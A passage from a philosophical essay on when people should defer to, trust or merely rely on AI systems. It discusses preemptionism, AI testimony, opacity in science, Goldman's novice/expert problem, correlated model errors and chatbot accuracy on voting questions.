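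Preemptionism about such systems has an obvious appeal, because some of them are very accurate in narrow fields and do not get tired. Lange rejects it because he thinks AI makes three familiar objections to preemptionism stronger:

- **Uncritical deference.** Authorities are fallible and may lack information that the user has. With an opaque system that is usually right, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
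- **Entrenchment.** People in a corrupt or irrational community learn to trust bad authorities. AI systems can also shape what users see, and they lack the hesitation or incoherence that may give a human authority away.
- **Loss of grounds.** Someone who preempts gives up their own reasons. A doctor who does this for an unexplained diagnosis has no medical reasons left for believing it.

Uncritical deference is a mistake that users may make, but the objection counts more against unrestricted preemptionism than against Grundmann's version. Under his version, a user with reason to think the system lacks some fact should keep using that fact. Entrenchment is a problem for the total evidence view too, because a person who grew up with distorted information will have distorted reasons to weigh. The loss of grounds is most serious for systems that output only a label or a score. A chatbot can supply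 reasons on request, although a user who cannot judge them may be little better off.

In place of preemptionism, Lange proposes that an AI system's output should add to the user's reasons without replacing them. Under his proposal, the user defers by default but should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that plausibly did not factor into the system's output.

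The woman with the painkiller would find these conditions hard to apply. No one has validated a general chatbot for a clearly defined domain. To detect recurring errors, she would need to assess its track record, which is difficult for a layperson. Consulting another authority takes time and perhaps money. She can notice that the chatbot lacks a relevant fact only if she knows the fact is relevant, and someone who has never heard that kidney disease affects the choice of painkiller will not think to mention her own. A user who knows too little to notice any of the four conditions will defer every time, and so will a professional who has lost the skill to notice them. Lange argues that his account protects expertise because experts must stay active enough to spot problems, but this requirement does not explain how they will keep the ability to do so.

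It is also unclear how much "otherwise, the user defers" differs from preemption. Grundmann would also let a layperson resist a verdict that falls outside the expert's field, that other experts reject, or that overlooks evidence she has. The two accounts differ more over a system's errors. On Lange's account, a radiologist who thinks a tool has misread several scans could treat her own readings as evidence against it. On Grundmann's, the tool's verdicts rule out those readings as evidence if it has already used the same images, so she would need other evidence, such as biopsy results.

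Lange has a good reply about competence, which is that some of the checks require no knowledge of the subject. In one of Grundmann's examples, five friends share a bill of 242 euros and one of them calculates that each owes 450. The others can reject the answer without doing the division, because a share cannot exceed the total. Lange also holds that a system qualifies as an authority only if it has sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing reliability checks and some means for users to detect when one of the four conditions holds. He concludes that few current systems qualify easily, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. His default therefore does not require the woman to defer to a general chatbot, but it also gives her no rule for using one, whereas weighing an answer by its likely reliability works for any source.

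The worry about hidden preemption can also be answered if deferring means accepting the system's answer while still counting one's own reasons. The pharmacist then accepts the tool's verdict that the drugs are unsafe together, but with 89 percent confidence instead of 95, and she has a reason to ask a colleague. This also supports Lange's claim that human oversight has a purpose apart from moral responsibility. In the example with independent errors, a reviewer who is right only 70 percent of the time and flags every disagreement will catch 35 of the source's 50 mistakes, but will also flag 285 correct answers. A reviewer whose judgment adds nothing will flag 278 answers and catch 14 mistakes, about as many as she would catch by flagging that many at random.

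## Trusting someone and relying on something

Calculating whether to defer to a source requires only its record. If the pharmacist's AI tool and an experienced colleague were equally accurate and made the same mistakes, she would have equal reason to believe either of them. But if both gave her a wrong answer, the colleague because he did not bother to look it up, she could reproach him and he would owe her an explanation. Reproaching the tool would be pointless. Most philosophers would say that she trusted her colleague and only relied on the tool.

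### What trust adds to reliance

Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier observes in *Trust and Antitrust* that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he owed them nothing. So people can rely on someone without trusting them. They may also keep relying after they stop trusting. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers with nowhere else to go may rely on the new security guards to deter poisoners, even though they no longer trust the people around them.

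According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think trust is a kind of reliance, but more than mere reliance. Someone who trusts a source also holds it answerable, so its failure can be a betrayal and not only a malfunction. Baier writes that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers ignore the difference between being betrayed and being let down. A pharmacist who carelessly misreads a database lets her patient down, whereas one who recommends a drug in return for a secret commission betrays the patient.

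Accounts of trust differ over what it adds to reliance. Baier argues that it adds confidence in the other person's goodwill. Someone who trusts leaves another person in a position to harm her, and is confident that the other will not take advantage. A chatbot's friendly tone is poor evidence that it wishes its user well, and most philosophers doubt that it wishes anything. However, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) cites philosophers who are open to present-day systems having mental states, though Bell presumes that they have none.

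Katherine Hawley bases trust on commitment rather than goodwill. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. This suits dealings with professionals, since a patient can trust a pharmacist who dislikes her. A chatbot can produce the words "I'll make sure this is right", but it is doubtful that they commit it to anything. The company that runs it can make commitments, such as to correct faults it learns of, and users can hold the company to them.

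C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that requires only that a person stop questioning, so people can easily come to trust a chatbot in this way. A climber can trust a rope like this, and the careless patient who took both tablets trusted her chatbot like this. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) distinguishes whether someone can feel such trust towards an object from whether relying on the object is justified. The patient's case shows that someone can feel this trust towards a chatbot, but not that her reliance on it was justified.

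Philosophers also disagree about whether trust is compatible with checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people who monitor others and constrain their behaviour may rely on them but do not trust them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether vigilance beyond some threshold rules out trust. In Koskinen's account, scientists trust one another while reviewing one another's papers and keeping records so that others can check their work. If checking does reduce trust, the careful patient who took the chatbot's answer to a pharmacist trusted it less than the careless patient did, even though her reliance was better founded.

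### What kind of source an AI answer is

One option is to treat an AI answer as an instrument reading. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg distinguishes instrument-based beliefs, which rely on an instrument's output, from testimony-based beliefs, which rely on what a speaker says. The fuel level in a car's tank causes the gauge's reading, and a driver who has seen the gauge be right many times has good reason to believe the next reading. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of instruments cover the device and the user's senses but neglect content expressed in ordinary language.

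That objection is not decisive, because a gauge reading also has content, such as that the tank is half full. The range of a chatbot's answers is a bigger difficulty. A gauge measures one quantity, so its past readings are good evidence about its next one, but a chatbot may be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Users can also challenge a chatbot's answer or ask a follow-up question, which a driver cannot do with a gauge. For such reasons, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, classify beliefs formed from chatbots as instrumental but distinct from other instrumental beliefs. Duede (2022) is more pessimistic and argues that none of three familiar kinds of justification supports relying on deep learning models, which include chatbots.

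Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the usual refusal to count AI answers as testimony in the full sense. A testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust. Intention is the easiest requirement to doubt, since readers learn about Sylvia Plath from her diaries, which she did not write for them. Responsibility is harder to give up, because people normally answer for the truth of what they tell others. Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer.

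Some philosophers accept machine testimony. Christopher Green argues that it needs no separate category, because beliefs from machines and from people can have the same content and epistemic status, and hearers form them with the same abilities. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony and calls Freiman's intermediate category unnecessary. Freiman worries that treating AI output as testimony erases the difference between a source that can be responsible and one that cannot. He also does not accept that the people who wrote the training texts are testifying as a group, since none of them intended to tell the user anything.

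Elizabeth Fricker's treatment of railway announcements suggests that the label matters less than the dispute implies. She calls an automated announcement "fake testimony", but holds that a traveller who discovers that a machine produced it may still have good grounds for believing it. Her position is compatible even with the view that chatbot output is fiction. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* reports Ruyant's proposal that chatbot answers are props in a game of make-believe, and adds that a sentence can be correct in the game and false of the world. A user who asks about her tablets still needs to know how often such sentences are also true of the world.

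Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for cases where the source is not human, as with an instrument, but the content comes in ordinary language, as with testimony. He later set three conditions for what he calls AI-testimony:

1. The output states a proposition, or the user can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generated the proposition and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
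3. Receiving the output feels to the user like receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree.

A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads fails the generation condition, because people composed it in advance. A brother's text message that a phone reads aloud also fails it, because the message is the brother's testimony. An answer from ChatGPT meets all three conditions.

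Freiman then says that a user gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this is too broad, because a chatbot's lucky guess about two medicines would count as knowledge. The conditions describe how an answer arises and how it feels to receive it, but not when a user has warrant to believe it. Bell similarly objects to new categories in general, which he thinks do little to answer practical questions. He suggests reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while remembering that this is only an analogy. Someone choosing between two chatbots could then use the tests for choosing between two experts, wherever the relevant similarities hold. A good record would count for either kind of source. An expert's fear of disgrace has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot, though the chatbot's maker may fear disgrace.

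A fourth position holds that fluent output only looks like testimony, and that the resemblance is harmful. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, define "epistemia" as the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces epistemic evaluation. A search engine user gets a list of documents to compare and judge, whereas a chatbot user gets one finished answer and can feel that she knows something without having judged anything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations, because diagnosing automation bias means assuming that the system could in principle deserve trust. They also hold that epistemia persists when the answers are accurate.

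Their case rests partly on the claim that language models cannot test or revise what they produce. That claim is too broad, since some systems can run code, look up documents and use the results to correct an answer. The concern about users can hold without that claim, but it needs narrowing, because Hardwig's layperson also receives finished verdicts and can still be rational in believing them. The fault is accepting an answer because it sounds right, when the user would have accepted a false answer in the same prose just as readily. By that standard, the careless patient suffers from epistemia, but a pharmacist who relies on a tool because she has read its audits does not.

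### Koskinen's argument about science

If the classification of AI answers leaves warrant open, it still matters whether anyone has to answer for them. Koskinen argues that in science somebody must, and that with many AI systems nobody can. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if scientists trust those colleagues, on rational grounds and with safeguards such as peer review.
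3. Trust of this kind is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
4. Scientists now depend in the same way on AI systems whose workings no human can fully grasp.
5. These systems are not responsible agents, and no human understands them well enough to take full, informed responsibility for them.
6. This dependence therefore lacks the trust that science requires.

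Scientists need more than competence from their colleagues, because a competent scientist can still fabricate data or steal ideas. Scientists also make value judgments as they work, such as which kind of error to risk, and their collaborators have to trust that those judgments are acceptable. Trust in people can also account for reliance on ordinary instruments, because a scientist who does not understand her microscope can trust its designers, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

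The argument depends on what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to people if, given their nature, they cannot know everything about it that bears on whether its results are right. Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Scientists will probably notice if a classifier calls a seagull a toaster, but they cannot notice every subtler error. She makes an exception for cases where an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists then justify it without relying on an opaque system. The careful patient used her chatbot in much the same way.

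#### Developers as the accountable party

Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that taking responsibility does not require full understanding. He develops the point in a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, where he argues that human minds are opaque too, since a scientist cannot be sure which features of an image influenced her own classification. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can still point to plaques on the scan and cite her training and her record. Developers can offer similar reasons for trusting an opaque classifier. They can estimate how much each feature of an image contributed to a result, then mask the features that seem important and see whether performance falls. Peters concludes that trust comes in degrees, and that developers who use several such methods can earn enough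 of it.

Koskinen answers that developers may be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for the choices made within it. She also holds that scientists do not have to explain what went on in their heads, because they justify a claim with public reasons that others can assess. Peters thinks her distinction between the two kinds of responsibility understates developers' responsibility, since they choose the training data, run the tests and can retrain a system that relies on the wrong features.

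Peters is right that nobody can demand complete understanding, since no scientist has it. But an institution's responsibility for a system differs from a speaker's responsibility for an assertion. A company can answer for how it tested a chatbot, whether it disclosed the failures it found and how quickly it corrected them. But probably nobody at the company considered whether this woman should take these two tablets, as her pharmacist did. She can therefore trust the company to test honestly, and it can betray her by hiding a bad result, but she can only rely on the particular answer, not trust it. Even responsibility for the system can be hard to assign when many people and firms contributed to it, a problem Freiman leaves for later work. Whether she has a legal claim against any of them is a separate question.

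#### Reliability without accountability

Another reply drops the requirement of trust. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results, for instance by validating its outputs, testing its robustness and examining its past successes and failures. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, applies a similar view to AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. He argues that relying on such a system requires reliability, not trust, but adds that trustworthy researchers must have established its reliability for the context in question.

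That addition concedes part of Koskinen's case, because trust is still necessary. But it is now trust in the people who tested the system, and it no longer requires anyone to understand the system's inner workings. This is reasonable, because testers can fully answer for their tests. AlphaFold shows how much may then depend on their testing. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that scientists mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value for further modelling, for example in drug discovery, and do experiments much later.

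Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor can have evidence that an opaque system is reliable and still not know that its output is correct. They assume that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false, and they argue that, from the doctor's perspective, the belief could easily have been false. Even if they are right, the doctor may still have enough warrant to act, which is often all that a patient needs.

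Reliability figures can also conceal the value judgments that concern Koskinen. Two drug-interaction checkers might each be tested on 1,000 pairs of drugs, of which 100 are dangerous. If one misses 50 dangerous pairs and raises no false alarms, while the other catches every dangerous pair but raises 50 false alarms, both are 95 percent accurate. A patient still has good reason to prefer the second. A reliabilist can deal with this by asking for both error rates, and then no one needs to trust the checker, though patients do need to trust whoever measured the rates and decided which ones to publish.

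### What a question about trust measures

Surveys of how much people trust AI can mix these attitudes together. Someone who answers "a great deal" may mean that she expects the answers to be accurate, that she no longer checks them, or that she thinks the company would put things right if they were wrong. Someone who answers "not much" may still use a chatbot every day because she cannot afford a doctor, just as Baier's customers still have to buy food.

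*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers who study how people work with machines call trust an attitude and reliance a behavioural choice, and warn against treating observed dependence as evidence that a system is trustworthy. Records of conversations with chatbots do not solve this problem, because they show what users typed next but not most of their beliefs and later decisions. The researchers' distinction differs from Baier's. Kant's neighbours could have been very confident about his walks, which would count as trust in this research but as mere reliance in hers.

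A better survey would ask about one recent answer: how likely the person thought it was to be right, whether and how they checked it, what they did because of it, and whom they would have held responsible if it had been wrong. It would still record only what people believe about their reliance. For example, a user's feeling of betrayal shows that she held a chatbot responsible, but doesn't show that a chatbot can be responsible. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that people may come to treat a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something more than an object and less than a person, and may then place undeserved trust in its answers.

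If an AI system can be relied on but not trusted, its apparent sincerity adds nothing to a user's warrant for relying on it. That warrant has to come from the system's record on similar questions, from checks that she or others can make, and from the people who build and test it. These supports are not independent. A patient, for example, knows the system's record mostly from what other people report. They can deceive her or be careless with the facts, and she can hold them to account if they do, so her reliance on the system rests partly on trust in them.

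## How a layperson can choose between conflicting experts, human or AI

Suppose the woman with the painkiller asks a second chatbot, and it tells her not to take the two tablets together. A default right to believe what she is told no longer helps, because it applies to both answers and she cannot believe both. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem. He asks whether someone who remains a novice can justifiably choose between two supposed experts, and on what evidence. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

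For Goldman, an expert has far more true beliefs about a field than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions. Whether or not a chatbot has beliefs, a user can ask how often it answers new questions in a field correctly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
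- appraisals by people who assess experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Choosing between experts is hard because they mostly argue from esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check from her own knowledge. For the woman, the claim that one drug slows the kidneys' removal of another is esoteric, while the claim that the leaflet names her blood-pressure tablet is exoteric, meaning she can check it herself.

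### Arguments, credentials and interests

A novice who cannot follow an argument between experts can still compare how they debate. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more, though this is not conclusive. He puts less trust in quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can give without any expertise.

A leading model can produce an orderly case for either side of most questions in seconds, so fluency hardly helps anyone choose between two models. Skill at rebuttal is not a safe guide either, because a chatbot that argues well against a rumour about voting machines may still get a voting deadline wrong. In June 2026, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about voting in ten American states. Some questions contained false or misleading claims about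 elections, and no model affirmed such claims more than 4 percent of the time. Yet 29 percent of the answers to plain English questions about how to vote were incomplete, outdated or wrong.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and basic facts that the examiners accept. AI models have scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A high score is evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but a pharmacist's licence also reflects supervised work with patients. The examiner may also be another AI model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marking model, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as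 correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. Models more accurate than the marking model received scores that were too low.

A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. The gap is still a good reason to look for a second source when a company reports on its own product, as AI developers do when they publish many of the scores people use to compare their models.

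But a conflict of interest does not always make answers less accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only Meta's chatbot tended to cite social media, particularly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Its answers that cited social media were wrong about as often as its other answers. A user could reasonably have distrusted the answers with those links, but doing so would not have helped them find the errors.

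### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. But if the woman cannot judge answers in pharmacology, she seems unable to judge whether past answers were right. Goldman answers that a statement only experts can judge at one time ("esoteric") can be one that anyone can judge at another ("exoteric"). In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that they have some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

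Similarly, someone who cannot fix an air conditioner can see that it runs again after an engineer has worked on it. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine from tens of thousands. Novices can then also trust people whom a proven expert has trained or recommends.

The woman's own experience is much weaker evidence. If a combination of drugs harms one person in a thousand, the other 999 may take it, feel fine and conclude that the chatbot was right. Questions about voting are easier to check, because election offices publish the answers and a voter who goes to a polling place can see whether it is open.

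In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In the nonprofit's announcement, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) gave a total of 151,872 answers for the whole project, which also covered questions about candidates.

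A record like this is useful because non-experts can check parts of it. But checking afterwards may not help the person who relied on the answer. For example, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed them would have learned of the mistake after losing the chance to register.

The record also may not carry over to another subject, or even to another language. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71 percent of English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55 percent of Spanish ones. Meta's chatbot scored 61 percent in English and 38 percent in Spanish, while GPT-5.5, the best of the six, scored 89 and 82. If translating a question can matter that much, a good record on voter registration is weak evidence about medicines. The voting figures may not last either, because developers can change how their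 products handle such questions as an election approaches.

Both tests found OpenAI's model far more accurate than Anthropic's. In June, 89 percent of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the October test, part of which used an interface meant for developers. De la Fuente and colleagues also reached Claude through a developer interface. If Claude is less accurate there than it is for ordinary users, both tests understate its accuracy, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The nonprofit replied to Anthropic that it got comparable results on the web version.

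### How much a second opinion adds

Goldman uses probability theory to show when agreement is worth something. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that the two tablets are safe together. A hearer who learns that source X asserts H should multiply the odds of H by a likelihood ratio:

Ratio for X = Pr(X asserts H, given that H is true) ÷ Pr(X asserts H, given that H is false)

If X asserts H 90 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is 9. Even odds then become 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 percent. If source Y asserts H as well, the ratio for the two together is:

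Ratio for X and Y = ratio for X × Pr(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ Pr(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

Y's agreement therefore adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. The table shows four cases with the same X.

| Source Y | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Combined ratio | Probability of H, from even odds |
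|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of X and equally reliable | 90% | 10% | 81 | 98.8% |
| Follows X blindly | 100% | 100% | 9 | 90% |
| Follows X most of the time, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 9 | 90% |
| Partly independent of X | 95% | 60% | 14.25 | 93.4% |

Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is just as likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, as in the second and third rows. One example is a blind follower who believes whatever a guru believes. The follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but the follower's opinion adds no evidence for someone who has already heard the guru's. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when another person repeats it.

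In the first row, X and Y are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, X's verdict gives no further information about Y's. Goldman points out that the agreement of two good sources adds weight even without full conditional independence, as the last row shows. Y might have run a separate experiment, or might have checked X's reasons for objections that X had missed and found that none succeeded. In both cases Y could have caught a mistake.

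A minority can therefore have the better evidence. Suppose two independent sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, assert H, while a guru of the same reliability and nine blind followers deny it. The two sources raise the odds of H by a factor of 81, and the other ten lower them by a factor of only 9. If the odds started even, H is now 90 percent probable, although ten of the twelve opinions are against it.

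The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a hearer may treat each new expert as independent and count how many are on each side. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field often take their views from some common third expert, even if they never influence each other directly. His reply applies at least as strongly to chatbots, which may have learned from many of the same texts. The woman should also let a second chatbot answer before showing it the first one's answer, which could lead it to repeat a mistake.

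### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested how much different models err together. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, on average across pairs of models. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and also for pairs of more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

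The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that one model errs when the other does. A user who wants a second opinion needs to know how often the second model would repeat the first one's mistake. That happens only when the second model errs on the same question and chooses the same wrong answer.

Other averages in the study make a rough estimate possible. A typical pair of Helm models from different companies gave the same answer to 69 percent of all questions, and to 24 percent of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two are equally accurate, their answers to 1,000 questions divide as follows:

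| Out of 1,000 questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both right | 591 |
| One right, one wrong | 246 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 98 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 65 |

Each model gets 286 questions wrong. The other model is also wrong on 163 of those (57 percent) and gives the same wrong answer on 98 (34 percent). A user who asks one such model gets a right answer 71 percent of the time. If a second model gives the same answer, the chance that it is right rises to 86 percent. It would rise to 95 percent if the models erred independently and chose at random among the wrong answers. A second model's agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

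In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute what such figures show about the models. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) The main objection is that models can get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models never fail on the easy half of a test, and each independently fails on 57 percent of the hard half. Each then gets 28.5 percent of the whole test wrong, and 57 percent of one model's errors are on questions that the other also gets wrong. This matches the overlap in the estimate above, although the two models have nothing in common except finding the same questions hard.

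Jo and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline from educational testing, called item response theory. In its simplest form:

Pr(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the baseline also accounts for especially tempting wrong answers. They then measured the agreement beyond what the baseline predicted. Once they included difficulty, this excess shrank substantially, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

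A second experiment makes this result less reassuring. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models from Helm, those models seemed almost unrelated, despite their probable similarities in design and training. As they added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own failures, so if every model in a sample fails the same question, it attributes the failures to difficulty rather than to similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether those models share anything beyond difficulty with the same questions. They do find some shared error on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models fall into two groups that seem to reflect who built them and from what, rather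 than which subjects they are good at.

This dispute affects the explanation of shared errors more than the value of a second opinion. If two models tend to fail on the same questions, for whatever reason, their agreement is weaker evidence for a user who cannot tell which questions are hard. The 86 percent estimate holds either way for those models and questions. But the cause affects what the user should do next. If the models went wrong because of their shared training, a pharmacist or a drug database may well catch the mistake. If the question is very hard, human experts may get it wrong too. Current models are more accurate than most of those in the two studies, so they make fewer mistakes. But the trend that Kim and colleagues found suggests that they may share a larger proportion of the mistakes they still make, and a shared mistake can reach many people at once.

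### Whether using the criteria already takes expertise

Goldman's five sources look like common sense, and Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use them and that they help to identify experts. But he argues that novices cannot use them to settle the disputes in which they most need help, because in a lasting public controversy, using each source well takes much of the expertise that novices lack.

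In a debate about climate change, for instance, a well-prepared lobbyist will outshine a scientist who isn't a skilled debater. Novices can find out that most climate scientists agree, but sceptics reply that the agreement comes from groupthink. To judge that reply, a novice would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another, which differs between fields.

Levy has the same doubt about credentials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed a hierarchy that a layperson can apply with a simple web search. It ranks people with a doctorate above those with a master's degree, active researchers above those who only have a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards higher still. Levy replies that lasting disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was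 an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about established science. Such campaigners also set up their own institutions and prizes.

Experts' interests are hard to compare because scientists have them too, including grants and prestige. The tobacco industry paid for real research into rare causes of lung cancer, and only someone who knew the field could see how that money distorted the overall picture. Track records are also hard to judge. A customer whose new brake pads work can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. On some questions, such as whether recessions raise or lower death rates, even experts cannot agree on what happened.

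Levy compares a novice who judges a dispute between experts to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgment in someone else's field. If trespassing makes experts unreliable, a novice is unlikely to do better, and knowing that a judgment was formed this way is a reason to stop trusting it. Levy thinks people use the criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities comes to trust the scientists they employ, and someone who trusts a sceptical broadcaster comes to trust its guests. Both may check credentials equally carefully, so telling the second person to check harder won't help.

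This is a strong objection to using the criteria as a neutral test in organised controversies, but it has less force for the everyday questions people put to chatbots. Levy grants that some track records are easy for anyone to understand, but says that disputes with such records tend not to last, because people have already used the evidence to settle them. When a voter gets different deadlines from two chatbots, nobody has settled the matter for her, but she can do so in a minute on the election office's website. After ten such checks, she will have some independent evidence of how accurate each chatbot is.

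She still has to trust the election office, so Levy is right that her checking extends trust she already has. But checking can also correct her trust, since she may start out trusting a chatbot and find that it is often wrong. The disagreement between Anthropic and the nonprofit's testers is better evidence for Levy's view. To decide whether testing Claude through a developer interface made it look worse, a reader would need to know how the two versions differ, and most readers can only side with whichever organisation they already trusted.

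### Better conditions for trust

Levy concludes that philosophers have little useful advice for novices and that effort should go into improving novices' surroundings instead. He compares this with trade, where buyers could no longer judge sellers by personal reputation once people moved freely between growing cities, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to vouch for goods and credit. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. Anderson also wants better conditions, but she thinks her criteria already work and that people need more encouragement to use them. She therefore emphasises conversation across party lines and exposure to varied information, whereas Levy would improve the signs of reliability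 themselves.

Voting information is a small example of what he has in mind. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that, from that autumn, ChatGPT would display information from the organisation Democracy Works when Americans asked about registration or polling places, and live vote counts from The Associated Press on election night. A voter who sees the display does not have to judge how much the model knows about deadlines, because the information comes from an organisation that specialises in them. De la Fuente and colleagues also recommend that election officials keep their websites current and readable by the software that gathers material for chatbots, and that governments encourage independent testing.

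Such arrangements work best where some institution already has the answer, as with a filing deadline or a known drug interaction. They help much less where experts disagree. They also let whoever runs the chatbot choose which institutions its users see, and Levy warns against giving governments, companies or individuals too much of that power. Independent tests can limit this power if they examine the product people use. Developer interfaces may not include the consumer versions' election safeguards, so testing through them could miss both the benefits and the mistakes of a display like OpenAI's.

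## What the calculator shows about harmless dependence

Hardly anyone needs Goldman's five kinds of evidence to choose a calculator, because two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. A shopper who uses one to work out a discount does not ask who made it. If she has forgotten how to do the sum on paper, she depends on the device completely, but few people would say she has lost any autonomy worth having.

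One reason is that calculators are accurate, but they also have other features that could make dependence on them harmless. Each can be stated as a condition and tested for any source:

1. The source does one narrow job, and its users know what the job is. A researcher can ask users which questions the source answers well and compare their replies with its tested range.
2. The same input always produces the same output. Anyone can test this by entering one question many times on different days.
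3. Most errors come from the user. A researcher can trace a sample of wrong results back to the question or to the source.
4. Users can check an answer cheaply, by a rough estimate or on a second device. Planted errors show how many of them actually do.
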